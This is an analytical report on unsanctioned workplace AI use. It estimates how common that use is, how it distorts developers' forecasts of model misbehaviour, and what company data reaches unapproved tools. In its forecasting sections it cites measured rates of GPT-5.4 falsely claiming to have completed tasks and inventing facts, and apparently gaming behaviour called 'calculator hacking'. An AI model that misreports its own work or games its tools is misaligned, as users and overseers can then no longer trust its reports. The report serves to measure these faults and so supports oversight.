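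Survey researchers can estimate s, the share of people using unapproved tools who admit it when asked directly, with a list experiment. They split respondents into two groups at random. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The other sees the same four plus "I have used an AI tool my employer has not approved". Respondents report only how many statements are true for them, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.4, the difference of 0.5 implies that about 50% have used an unapproved tool. If only 35% of a comparable sample admit it when asked directly, and nobody says yes by mistake, then s is about 70%.

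Randomised response works in a similar way. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't reveal any individual's true answer. If 70% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully. The estimated share is therefore 20 out of 50, or 40%.

Both methods need many respondents. In a list experiment with 1,000 people in each group and answers that vary with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a direct question to 2,000 people. Neither method corrects for employees who don't know their employer's rules, because they can answer honestly and still be wrong. Asking which product and account people used, and checking the answers against the employer's list, would address this problem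 better than more privacy would.

### What monitoring software records

Telemetry avoids problems of memory and embarrassment. Its weakness is that it records accounts and connections, and has to infer approval from them.

Netskope found that the share of AI users at its customers who sign in with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share using accounts their organisation manages rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%. Netskope takes the overlap as a sign that managed accounts don't yet offer the convenience or features people want.

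The number of people using AI apps tripled over the year in the average organisation, so the number using personal accounts rose even though their share of users fell from 78% to 47%. An organisation that started with 100 AI users would have had 78 on personal accounts. A year later it would have had 300 users, with 141 (47%) on personal accounts, or 1.8 times as many. The table applies the same calculation to each group.

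| AI users at Netskope's customers | Share at start | Share at end | Growth in number of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any use of a personal account | 78% | 47% | 1.8 times |
| Personal account only | 74% | 38% | 1.5 times |
| Any use of a managed account | 25% | 62% | 7.4 times |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 6.8 times |

The growth column is based on the assumption that the threefold increase and the percentages cover the same mix of organisations, which may not be quite true. It is still fairly certain that the number of people on personal accounts rose, since it would have fallen only if total users had grown less than about 1.7-fold.

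Since then the shift to managed accounts has almost stopped. Lagonsin (2026), in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*, reported on newer data from June 2025 to July 2026, in which 30% of AI users used only personal apps and another 14% used both personal and managed apps, for a total of 44%. The decline in personal app use levelled off around March 2026, and use has since begun to edge up. According to the report, some organisations may be restricting personal tools without moving all their staff to approved ones.

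Netskope's figures for the share of all staff using personal AI accounts are much less consistent. In a typical month of 2025, 15% of staff used AI apps and 47% of those used personal accounts, which implies about 7% of all staff. In the newer data, the share of staff using AI each week rose from 34% to 59% over the year. If 44% of those people used personal accounts, they would make up 26% of all staff. Growth alone can't explain such a jump in nine months.

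In Netskope's *An AI Reality Check* (2026), 44% of employees used at least one AI application each week in February 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. That 19% weekly share is higher than the 15% monthly share reported for later in 2025, even though everyone who uses AI in a given week also uses it in that month. The two figures therefore probably count different things. The report with the 15% figure puts the average organisation at 8 generative AI apps, while *An AI Reality Check* puts it at 60 AI apps, so the second count must include many products that the first leaves out.

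In that February snapshot, 12% of all staff used personal AI apps each week. That is 27% of the AI users, far below the 44% to 47% in the other two datasets but close to the 30% who used only personal apps. Netskope describes the 12% as people bypassing approved tools, so the figure may cover only the most committed users of personal apps and leave out people who switch between the two, including many occasional users.

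### The 45% that Verizon did not find

The telecoms company Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including security firms and insurers, in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on corporate devices, meaning they accessed an AI platform at least once every 15 days, and that 67% of users reached AI platforms through non-corporate accounts. IT Brew reported that the figures a year earlier were 15% and 72%.

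The 45% has since been reported as a figure for shadow AI. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes the 45% as regular users of AI, "authorized or not". But according to the summary at the top of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. Further down the same release, the 45% is the share of employees who frequently use AI tools, whether approved or not being left unstated. Verdict repeated the shadow AI version and added that 67% of these shadow AI users connected through non-corporate accounts. That would mean a third of them used shadow AI through corporate accounts, which is possible but isn't what Verizon measured.

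If the 67% applies to the regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through a non-corporate account on a company device. The same calculation gives 11% for the year before. So Verizon's data, like Netskope's, show a slightly smaller share of users on outside accounts but many more such users in total, 2.8 times as many in Verizon's case. Part of that growth may come from changes in who supplies the data, which Verizon gives as one reason for a recent fall in recorded insider breaches.

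Verizon also found that in the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. This is a more direct measure of approval than an account name, because somebody has compared the extension with what the company allows. But an installed extension may go unused for months, and a person can use an unapproved chatbot without installing one.

### Counting conversations

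Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai bought. About 47% of AI conversations at LayerX's customers ran under personal identities. This share is more directly relevant to OpenAI's deployment simulation than the share of people who use personal accounts, because the simulation samples messages, not people.

The other 53% of conversations used corporate identities, but 14.4% of those were on personal subscriptions that people had opened with a work email address. The employer would have no control over these accounts, even though login records would show a company address. Including these conversations brings the unmanaged share to about 55% of all conversations.

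Use is very uneven. The average user had 36 conversations, but each of the top 5% had at least 144, so that group accounts for at least a fifth of the total. Unsanctioned use makes up a smaller share of conversations than of people if the heaviest users tend to have managed accounts, and a larger share if they tend to be enthusiasts with their own subscriptions. Akamai's figures don't show which kind of account the heaviest users have, but they do show a large difference between products. More than 60% of ChatGPT conversations ran under personal identities, compared with about 9% for Microsoft 365 Copilot. A firm that rolls out Copilot may therefore look well governed in its Copilot logs while its staff keep using ChatGPT.

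LayerX found that 18% of employees used AI in a week and 30% in a month. The monthly figure is twice the 15% in Netskope's report on the year to October 2025, but both LayerX figures are well below Verizon's 45% and the weekly shares of 44% and 59% in Netskope's 2026 data. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. LayerX counted people who wrote prompts, whereas Verizon counted people who accessed an AI platform, which could include someone who opened a page and typed nothing.

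LayerX's earlier *Browser Security Report 2025* found that 71.6% of access to generative AI tools went through non-corporate accounts. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 47%, because it measures access rather than conversations. A person who opens ChatGPT ten times and has one long conversation counts differently in each. The size of the fall therefore means little, although its direction agrees with Netskope's trend.

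### What telemetry misses and what it wrongly includes

Telemetry generally counts personal accounts, which inflates the count of unsanctioned use. An employee using a personal account on a work laptop may be asking a personal question, such as what to cook for dinner, or may have the employer's permission.

Other gaps deflate it, probably by more:

- A private phone or home computer lies outside the employer's monitoring, and blocking chatbots can widen this gap.
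- Network monitoring misses laptops outside the corporate network, as Canale and Soulis point out, as well as locally run models. Lagonsin reports that 41% of organisations in Netskope's data run models with Ollama. One developer's experiment would be enough to put a firm in that 41%, so it gives no idea of the number of people.
- An approved account used for an unapproved purpose looks exactly like approved use.
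- Firms that buy no monitoring don't appear at all.

The last gap, between Netskope's customers and other workplaces, is the hardest to assess. Among Netskope's customers, 90% block at least some AI apps. A typical small business probably doesn't, which suggests that unsanctioned use is more common elsewhere. But it could also be less common, because some companies may have bought monitoring when their staff were already pasting things into chatbots, and workplaces with little office work may use less AI of any kind.

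Some evidence suggests that organisations miss a lot of unsanctioned use. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of shadow IT, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent. They also cite a vendor's statement that security programmes detect about a third of their organisation's AI footprint. That statement does not justify tripling the telemetry figures. The vendor has a commercial interest in the estimate because it sells a way of finding the rest. A footprint also consists of tools and installations, not users, so ten undiscovered tools could all belong to one engineer.

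A rough calculation with Verizon's 30% shows how the errors might combine. Suppose a fifth of those employees use their personal accounts only for private matters, which leaves 24% of staff. Suppose also that a tenth of the remaining 76% use unapproved AI for work on a private phone or through some other route that the monitoring misses. That adds about 8 points and brings the total to 32%. If the proportion is a quarter instead of a tenth, the total is 43%. Nobody has measured either proportion well, and the second affects the total more.

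### A defensible range

The table makes the main figures as comparable as possible. Several entries are products of two published numbers, calculated on the assumption that both describe the same people.

| Source and period | What it counts | Share of AI users | Share of all staff covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | Bringing one's own AI tools | 78% | 59% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Admitted breaches of AI policy | 44% or more | 26% to 44% |
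| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | AI use outside IT's oversight | 29% to 48% | 20% to 33% |
| LexisNexis, 2026 | Use without formal approval | Not available | 53% |
| Verizon, to November 2025 | Non-corporate accounts on company devices | 67% | 30% |
| Netskope, to October 2025 | Personal accounts, monthly | 47% | 7% |
| Netskope, February 2026 | Personal apps, weekly | 27% | 12% |
| Lagonsin on Netskope, to July 2026 | Personal apps, weekly | 44% | 26% |

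A defensible estimate for 2026 is that 20% to 45% of employees at large organisations use AI for work without approval in a typical month, with about 30% as the best single guess. The range reflects a judgement about which errors are likely and is not a statistical confidence interval. Netskope's two lowest figures fall below it because one rests on a narrow list of apps and the other seems to omit people who use both kinds of account. Neither figure includes phones. The LexisNexis and Microsoft figures are above the range because they describe professionals and knowledge workers, and because "without formal approval" and "bringing your own" include some use that a manager has accepted. A share near 50% would not be surprising at a law firm or software company. The share should be lower for a whole national workforce, which includes people who rarely use a computer at work.

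The share is higher among people who already use AI at work, probably between 40% and 65%. This figure is more relevant to a developer, whose picture of deployment concerns only people who use the product. The range is wide mainly because Netskope reports that 47% of users were on outside accounts, while Verizon reports 67% over nearly the same period. Their definitions and customers differ, and neither publishes enough detail to reconcile the two figures.

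The trend in unsanctioned AI use is easier to establish than its level. Through 2025, employers moved a growing share of users onto managed accounts, but the number of people using personal accounts also rose. By July 2026, the share on managed accounts had stopped growing at Netskope's customers, and total use was still rising.

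## How hidden use changes the mix of tasks

Developers' safety forecasts could still be right even if about 30% of employees use unapproved AI. Those employees may ask for much the same things as the people in the developer's sample, and the model may misbehave equally often with both groups. The forecast error depends on how much the tasks differ and whether the model misbehaves more often on tasks missing from the sample.

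### What people ask unapproved tools to do

The most detailed account of these tasks comes from the Australian infrastructure study. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, held one interview at each of 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten supply water or sewerage services, ten supply energy and seven run communications networks. The researchers recruited senior staff through professional networks and asked what unapproved use they had seen or suspected, and in what kinds of work. Three researchers coded the first six interviews together to agree on a scheme, then coded the rest separately.

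Leaders at 26 of the 27 organisations described unapproved use as common. The exception had blocked chatbots early. The leaders mentioned four kinds of task:

- drafting, editing and summarising documents, which came up most often and included reports, emails, regulatory text, slides and training materials
- research, such as background on regulations or market conditions, and in one case a ten-page report made with Google's Gemini
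- coding, mostly help with writing or debugging, which came up less consistently
- home-made systems for searching internal documents, at a small number of organisations

ChatGPT was the tool they named most often. They mentioned Claude mainly for code and Gemini mainly for research.

This ranking reflects how often leaders mentioned a task, not how many messages or hours it involved. Leaders know what their logs show, what staff tell them and what they do themselves (one had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report). They are less likely to know about tasks that staff would rather hide from them. Infrastructure operators are also heavily regulated, so the mix of tasks at an advertising agency could be quite different.

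None of the leaders interviewed reported unapproved agents, and one called the use at their organisation "very casual shadow AI". This is fairly weak evidence that such agents are absent, because a home-made agent leaves few traces and the interviews ended in April 2026. On managed accounts, agents have been spreading beyond engineering. OpenAI reports that, at its enterprise customers, weekly users of its agent Codex have grown 108-fold in legal teams and 41-fold in sales teams since February, but it doesn't give the starting numbers.

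### What developers' usage data can identify

AI developers have much better records of tasks than employers do, but each of their usage studies covers only certain products or plans. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to sort 8.7 million messages from managed ChatGPT Enterprise accounts at 973 organisations, about six months after each organisation had adopted the product. Writing, communication and information synthesis were the most common uses. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a week, according to TechInformed, and nearly half did technical digital work. The mix varies by department. Almost half of the messages from software and data teams concern coding, according to OpenAI's figures for organisations, and a tenth of those from finance teams concern analysis and calculation.

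The main source on private accounts is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026. OpenAI uses a model to label each sampled message as work or not work, and its published instructions to the model give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work. Few employees would type such a complaint into an account their employer can log, so private accounts probably receive some kinds of work that managed accounts rarely do. But the data don't show whether an employer approved the work, or whether the user has an employer at all.

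Work makes up a shrinking share of the messages on private accounts. Non-work messages rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total in OpenAI's 2025 study, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. The number of work messages still grew in the 2025 study, but more slowly than the number of non-work messages. Netskope's data on personal accounts showed the same pattern of a falling share and a rising total.

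Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, come closest to observing unsanctioned use directly. They analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual ChatGPT accounts of people in the United States who also had accounts under ChatGPT Business, a workplace plan. They linked the accounts to learn people's occupations, but the link also shows that OpenAI can identify some of the work people do on individual accounts despite having a managed one. About 61.5% of the messages concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks from another occupation, such as a salesperson calculating financial data.

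Nobody knows how much of that work broke an employer's rules. Some of the workspaces have only two to five seats, so the user may well own the business. Chin and Richmond also didn't compare these messages with those the same people sent from their Business accounts. That comparison would show which tasks people save for their private accounts.

Anthropic's studies divide use by product. Its June Economic Index report on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Of the work conversations in Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, an agent for office tasks, a fifth produced a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% a draft email, and 6% a summary or analysis. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. In about 70% of them, a model could infer the user's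 occupation from the transcript.

| Study | What it covers | Can it identify work on private accounts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Enterprise | No, it excludes personal accounts |
| OpenAI's Signals data | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Yes, but not whether the user has an employer |
| Chin and Richmond | Individual ChatGPT accounts of US users who also have ChatGPT Business | Yes, and it links the work to a managed account, but not to the employer's approval |
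| Anthropic's June Economic Index | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code and Anthropic's own API | It identifies work, but reports results by product and not by who manages the account |
| Anthropic's coding study | Interactive Claude Code sessions | It infers occupations, but not who manages the account |

The tasks in these studies look much alike. Writing comes first in the Australian leaders' accounts and is among the most common uses of ChatGPT Enterprise, and work conversations with Claude most often produce documents. The categories differ too much for an exact comparison, but nothing here suggests that employees use private accounts for a completely different kind of work. The larger differences are probably in details that task labels omit, such as whether the text arrived as an attachment, which product handled it, and whose data it contained.

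### From task shares to forecast error

To calculate the effect on a forecast, divide all use of a model into segments, such as summaries of pasted text on private accounts. Let w be a segment's share of the evaluation sample, v its share of real use, and r its misbehaviour rate in faults per 100,000 responses. The forecast is the sum of w × r over all segments, and the true rate is the sum of v × r. The difference is

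error = true rate − forecast = Σ (v − w) × r

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. The shares have to count responses, not people, because the misbehaviour rate does too.

Suppose the sample covers only one segment, which has 10 faults per 100,000, and the unsampled 20% of use has 40 per 100,000. The sampled segment makes up all of the sample but only 80% of real use, so its term is (0.8 − 1) × 10 = −2. The unsampled segment's term is (0.2 − 0) × 40 = 8. The two terms add up to an error of 6, so the true rate is 16 per 100,000, compared with 10 in the sample.

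If both rates had been 10, the terms would have been −2 and 2, which cancel, so the forecast would have been exactly right. With equal rates, the forecast is right however much use the sample misses. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the rates affect the error only by how much they differ.

With one sampled and one unsampled segment, the formula has a simpler form. If u is the unsampled share of use, and the unsampled rate is k times the sampled rate, then

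true rate ÷ forecast = 1 + u(k − 1)

If a fifth of use is unsampled, the true rate is five times the forecast when k is 21. In the example, that means 210 faults per 100,000 in the unsampled segment. The table shows the ratio of the true rate to the forecast in other cases.

| Unsampled rate compared with sampled rate | 10% of use unsampled | 20% of use unsampled | 50% of use unsampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
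| Half as high | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as high | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 times as high | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 21 times as high | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Leaving out a segment can make a forecast much too low but only slightly too high. If the model never misbehaved in the unsampled 20%, the true rate would be 8, so a forecast of 10 would be 25% too high.

A 21-fold difference is more plausible for some faults than others. A model can't misuse a browser it doesn't have, so faults involving tools can be absent in one product and frequent in another. But GPT-5.4 invented facts in about 322 of every 100,000 responses in the traffic OpenAI measured. A rate 21 times as high would mean nearly 6,800, or about one response in 15. The same model is unlikely to do that badly on emails and summaries just because an employer hadn't approved its use.

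A forecast can be wrong even if its sample includes every segment of use, because the segments' shares can change. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic classed as fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Suppose the model misbehaved 100 more times per 100,000 responses when fixing code than in other work, and that sessions were about equally long. A forecast based on October's shares would then have overestimated misbehavior in April by 14 cases per 100,000 responses, even if the same uses were approved in both months.

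The mix of tasks in chat also changes over time. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. In the June report, personal use of chat and Cowork was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

The formula also shows why a forecast can be accurate for a whole product but wrong for an office. People are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task when they are at work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Some faults, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, occur mostly in response to these requests. Williams and colleagues recorded that fault in 259 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. In an invented example where 30% of messages concern work, rates of 400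 per 100,000 at work and 200 elsewhere would average 260, close to the recorded figure. An office that relied on that average would underestimate how often it would get false claims.

### Weighting by severity

A misbehaviour rate counts an invented figure in a regulatory filing and an invented detail in a pub quiz as one fault each. To estimate harm instead, multiply each term by h, the average harm from a fault in that segment:

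error in expected harm = Σ (v − w) × r × h

If a fault in the earlier example does one unit of harm in the sampled segment and five in the unsampled one, the forecast is still 10 units per 100,000 responses, but the true figure is 0.8 × 10 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 × 5 = 48. The forecast understates the number of faults by a factor of 1.6 and the harm by a factor of 4.8. It can now be wrong even when both segments have the same misbehaviour rate. With 10 faults per 100,000 in each, the true harm would be 18 units, or 1.8 times the forecast.

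Unsanctioned work might well be more severe than average in this sense. The Australian leaders mentioned regulatory text and technical reports, which other people rely on. A marketer who asks about contract law, or a salesperson who asks about accounts, is less likely than a specialist to notice a mistake. Chin and Richmond could not observe whether a specialist reviewed such work.

However, a lot of the work the leaders described was ordinary drafting, where a fault might waste a few minutes of someone's time. Conversations like those in OpenAI's sample can also cause harm. People use private accounts to ask about medical symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and a bad answer to one of those questions can do more damage than almost any faulty slide deck. Severity weights should therefore differ by fault. Office work would probably count for more when the fault is an invented fact or a false claim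 of completion, and for less when it is encouragement of emotional dependence.

### How large the error is likely to be

The best evidence on size comes from the errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays the openings of past conversations with an unreleased model. A forecast made this way can fail because people have started to ask for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes for GPT-5.4:

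1. They replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real misbehaviour rates. The conversations matched, so any difference had to come from the environment.
2. They replayed older conversations, from GPT-5.2's release, with GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment. Any difference between this replay and the first had to come from the conversations.

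The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error among the 20 faults would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with 21-fold for calculator hacking in the actual forecast. The researchers suspect that most of the environment error came from using different software to generate the simulated responses, and say they have since fixed this. Errors from the environment and the sample sometimes partly cancelled out, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the sample was right.

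A second test used conversations much less like current use. They came from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a fault about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

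Using the WildChat conversations increased the average error by only about 40%. This is fairly reassuring, because the conversations were about two years old and people who know that a conversation will be published have good reason not to paste in a client's contract.

But both tests are limited because Williams and colleagues measured the "real" rates in traffic they had filtered the same way as the sample, removing enterprise accounts, attachments, API calls and users who had opted out. An excluded segment therefore has w = 0 in the sample and v = 0 in the traffic used to check the forecast, so (v − w) × r is zero however often the model misbehaves there.

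The 2.5-fold figure also reflects a small change in the conversations. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The comparison shows how much difference a few months make on the same product with broadly the same kinds of user, but it gives little indication of how a chat on a private account differs from a script that processes invoices.

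For common faults in ordinary chat, the measured rate is probably within a factor of three of the true rate, which includes unsampled work. A larger error would require either a very large unsampled share or a much bigger difference between the rates in sampled and unsampled work than the WildChat test suggests. There is no similar basis for estimating the error for attachments, scripts or agents. Williams and colleagues say that somebody would need to test separately whether public data can stand in for real traffic when models act as agents.

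### Three objections

How often a model misbehaves depends partly on the request and the tools. An employee on a private account normally gets the same model as millions of other people, and the model's general tendencies carry over, which is probably why two-year-old conversations were still useful for forecasting. But the rate of a particular misbehaviour can differ between settings. Calculator hacking, for example, was much more common in the real ChatGPT than in the simulated one.

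People also work differently in different products. In Anthropic's data, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. A user who reads 13 drafts has more chances to catch a fault than one who reads a single draft, and the model's average fault rate can't reflect that difference.

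Stress tests do not depend on typical use, so they can't show how often office workers will encounter a fault. OpenAI's hard-prompt benchmark found no unsafe responses about extremism from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Over the same four releases, the real rate per 100,000 responses went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and then to 4.6. These rates are small, but the benchmark detected none of the changes.

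The results for help with non-violent crime were similar. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses on the hard prompts, and the projection from the benchmark was 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A developer that replaced forecasts with stress tests would avoid errors in the task mix, but would have no estimate of how often these cases occur.

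Chin and Richmond found plenty of work on private ChatGPT accounts, and much private-account work is already in the sample. But the Australian leaders also described staff uploading spreadsheets and reports, and the simulation leaves out attachments. The sample therefore covers typed and pasted work much better than other unsanctioned work.

The simulation may even give pasted work too much weight, because it also leaves out approved work on ChatGPT Enterprise. Suppose that 60% of all ChatGPT use is private, 20% is unsanctioned work pasted into private accounts, and 20% is approved work on managed accounts. If the model commits 40 faults per 100,000 responses in the unsanctioned work and 10 in everything else, the true rate is 16, the same as in the first example, where the forecast was 10 because the sample missed the faulty segment. This time the sample leaves out the approved work, so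 unsanctioned work makes up 25% of it and the forecast is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 17.5, which is too high.

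## What company data reaches unapproved tools

A usage study can show that someone asked for a summary, but not whether they were allowed to share the document. In its help pages for consumer accounts, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". Workplace monitoring suggests that employees still send a lot of sensitive company data to AI tools.

### One report in two accounts

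If the consultant from the earlier example attaches the client's report to a chat in a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI then holds a copy on its own systems or a service provider's, in the United States or elsewhere. Under the terms in force in December 2026, authorised staff and service providers may open it to investigate abuse or a security incident, support the user, handle a legal matter or improve models. The consultant can opt out only of its use to improve models.

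According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the opt-out applies only to new conversations, so it does not cover a report the consultant uploaded the week before. If the consultant opts out and later gives a summary a thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

When the consultant deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI doesn't train on Temporary Chats, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The firm can't delete anything itself, and if the consultant changes jobs, the report stays in the private account.

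With ChatGPT Enterprise, the firm makes most of these decisions, including how long to keep data and who has access to it. OpenAI does not train on the data by default. When an employee leaves, the firm's retention policy applies to their chats and files, which OpenAI says may be kept indefinitely or for a fixed period such as 90 days. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a record of changes to OpenAI's terms, reports that since 28 May 2026 workspace administrators have been able to view, export and delete any user's conversations.

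| Question | Personal ChatGPT account | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may read the report? | The consultant, and authorised OpenAI staff and service providers for the purposes above | The consultant and the firm's administrators, although OpenAI still holds the copy |
| How long does OpenAI keep it? | Until the consultant deletes it, then usually up to 30 days | As long as the firm's policy allows, although some files can expire sooner |
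| May OpenAI train on it? | Yes, unless the consultant has opted out | Only if the firm agrees |
| Who can delete it? | The consultant | The consultant or the firm |
| What can the firm reconstruct later? | At most what its own monitoring recorded | Conversations and saved files that it has retained |

The managed account also has limits. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an Enterprise file that nobody saved to the product's file library can expire after 48 hours, even if the firm keeps chats for much longer. An investigator might then find the consultant's question and the model's summary but not the report. ConductAtlas also notes that OpenAI may keep deleted conversations beyond 30 days when reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm.

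Small firms often buy ChatGPT Business instead, which also keeps their data out of training by default but gives them less control over how long it is kept. OpenAI lists retention control only for its Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans, and it keeps a departed Business user's chats and files indefinitely.

Other developers make a similar distinction between consumer and business accounts, but their data retention periods differ. Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, the company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days if the user declines. Those terms did not apply to its business products. An employee's choice of personal chatbot therefore affects how long a client's data exists outside the firm, though the employee probably doesn't know this.

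Permission to train on a report doesn't mean a later model will repeat it. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. But an unreleased design or a client's profit margins are not personal information, so a filter for names and addresses could leave them in.

### What monitoring software detects

Many employers run data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing text and files for material the employer has restricted. In the year to October 2025, Netskope recorded an average of 223 violations a month per organisation in generative AI apps. Source code accounted for 42%, regulated data such as personal, financial or health records for 32%, and intellectual property such as contracts and internal research for 16%. Passwords and keys often appear too, usually inside code or configuration files.

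In the average organisation, about 3% of AI users committed one of these violations in a given month. The most affected quarter of organisations averaged 2,100 violations a month, committed by 13% of their AI users.

The count covers approved AI apps as well as unapproved ones. A violation in an approved app is still unsanctioned use, because the employer has not approved using that data for that purpose. If the employee used a managed account, though, business terms cover the data, and the employer can probably find and delete it.

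Source code makes up a much larger share of violations in AI apps than in personal cloud apps such as a private Google Drive, where it accounts for 15% and regulated data for 54%. We would expect this if developers paste code into chatbots for debugging. But the detection software also finds some kinds of data more easily than others. Code and card numbers have a recognisable form, while a paragraph about a planned merger looks like any other paragraph. Intellectual property may therefore make up more than 16% of the sensitive data employees send.

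Personal cloud apps are still a more common route than AI apps. In Netskope's data, 31% of staff uploaded something to a personal cloud app each month, about twice the share who used AI apps.

Verizon found a similar pattern in 858,440 data loss prevention events involving AI tools. Source code was again the most common type of data, followed by images and structured data, such as spreadsheets and database extracts. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of violations. Unauthorised AI use had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data, and its share had quadrupled from the year before. Verizon pools data from many security firms, so its figures and Netskope's may not be fully independent.

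### Why violations doubled while prompts rose sixfold

Over the same year, the number of prompts at Netskope's typical customer rose from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, while violations only doubled. If each violation corresponds to one prompt, the detected rate fell from about 3.7 to 1.2 per 100 prompts. This might look like evidence that employees have become more careful, but the number of detected violations depends on three things:

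detected violations = prompts × share containing restricted data × share of those detected

Prompts rose sixfold but detections only doubled, so detections per prompt fell by two thirds. The figures alone can't show whether employees put restricted data in a smaller share of prompts or the software caught a smaller share of the prompts that contained it. If employees were as careful as before, the share of restricted prompts the software catches has fallen by two thirds, and exposure has risen sixfold. If the software is as good as before, exposure has only doubled.

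Netskope attributes the slow growth in recorded violations to weak detection, because half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps. The missing policies are a good reason to think the count is too low, but they don't by themselves explain the slow growth, since organisations without a policy would have missed violations in the first year too. Detection would have got worse only if AI use grew fastest where nobody was checking, or if employees moved towards material that the software recognises less easily. Both are plausible, but Netskope, which sells the controls it recommends, doesn't show that either happened.

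The rate per prompt could have fallen for more innocent reasons. The number of users tripled and each user sent about twice as many prompts, many of which may have been follow-ups such as "make it shorter" that contain no new data. If half of all prompts in the second year were extra follow-ups, the rate would have dropped from 3.7 to about 1.9 per 100. The move to managed accounts could explain some of the further drop to 1.2, since an employer may allow source code in the tool it bought and forbid it everywhere else.

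Exposure at these organisations therefore probably grew two- to sixfold. Its absolute level is harder to estimate because nobody knows what share of restricted prompts the software catches.

### From a violation to a harm

The average Netskope customer has 223 violations a month, or about seven a day, but a violation is not necessarily a data breach. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, and explicitly excludes potential exposure. In the case of a violation, the software may have blocked the upload, or the "customer record" may have been test data. Even if a real record reached the AI tool's developer, there may be no harm unless somebody misuses it, an attacker steals it or a model later outputs it.

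Harm can also occur even if no outsider reads the data. Uploading a client's report may itself break a consultant's confidentiality agreement, and an organisation that loses track of personal records may have to investigate and notify everyone affected.

IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed the newest study of what these events cost. For the study, the Ponemon Institute, a research company, examined breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, up from 20% a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Of the shadow AI incidents, 49% led to data loss or compromise and 42% disrupted operations.

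The $0.4 million gap understates the difference between breaches with and without shadow AI, because the average for all breaches includes those with it. If 43% of the breaches involved shadow AI, the other 57% must have cost about $4.69 million on average, which makes the difference about $0.7 million. This is approximate, since Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, which may not be the same as a share of breaches. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the costs as $5.39 million "versus" $4.63 million. The second figure is what shadow AI breaches cost the year before, though a reader could mistake it for the cost of breaches without shadow AI.

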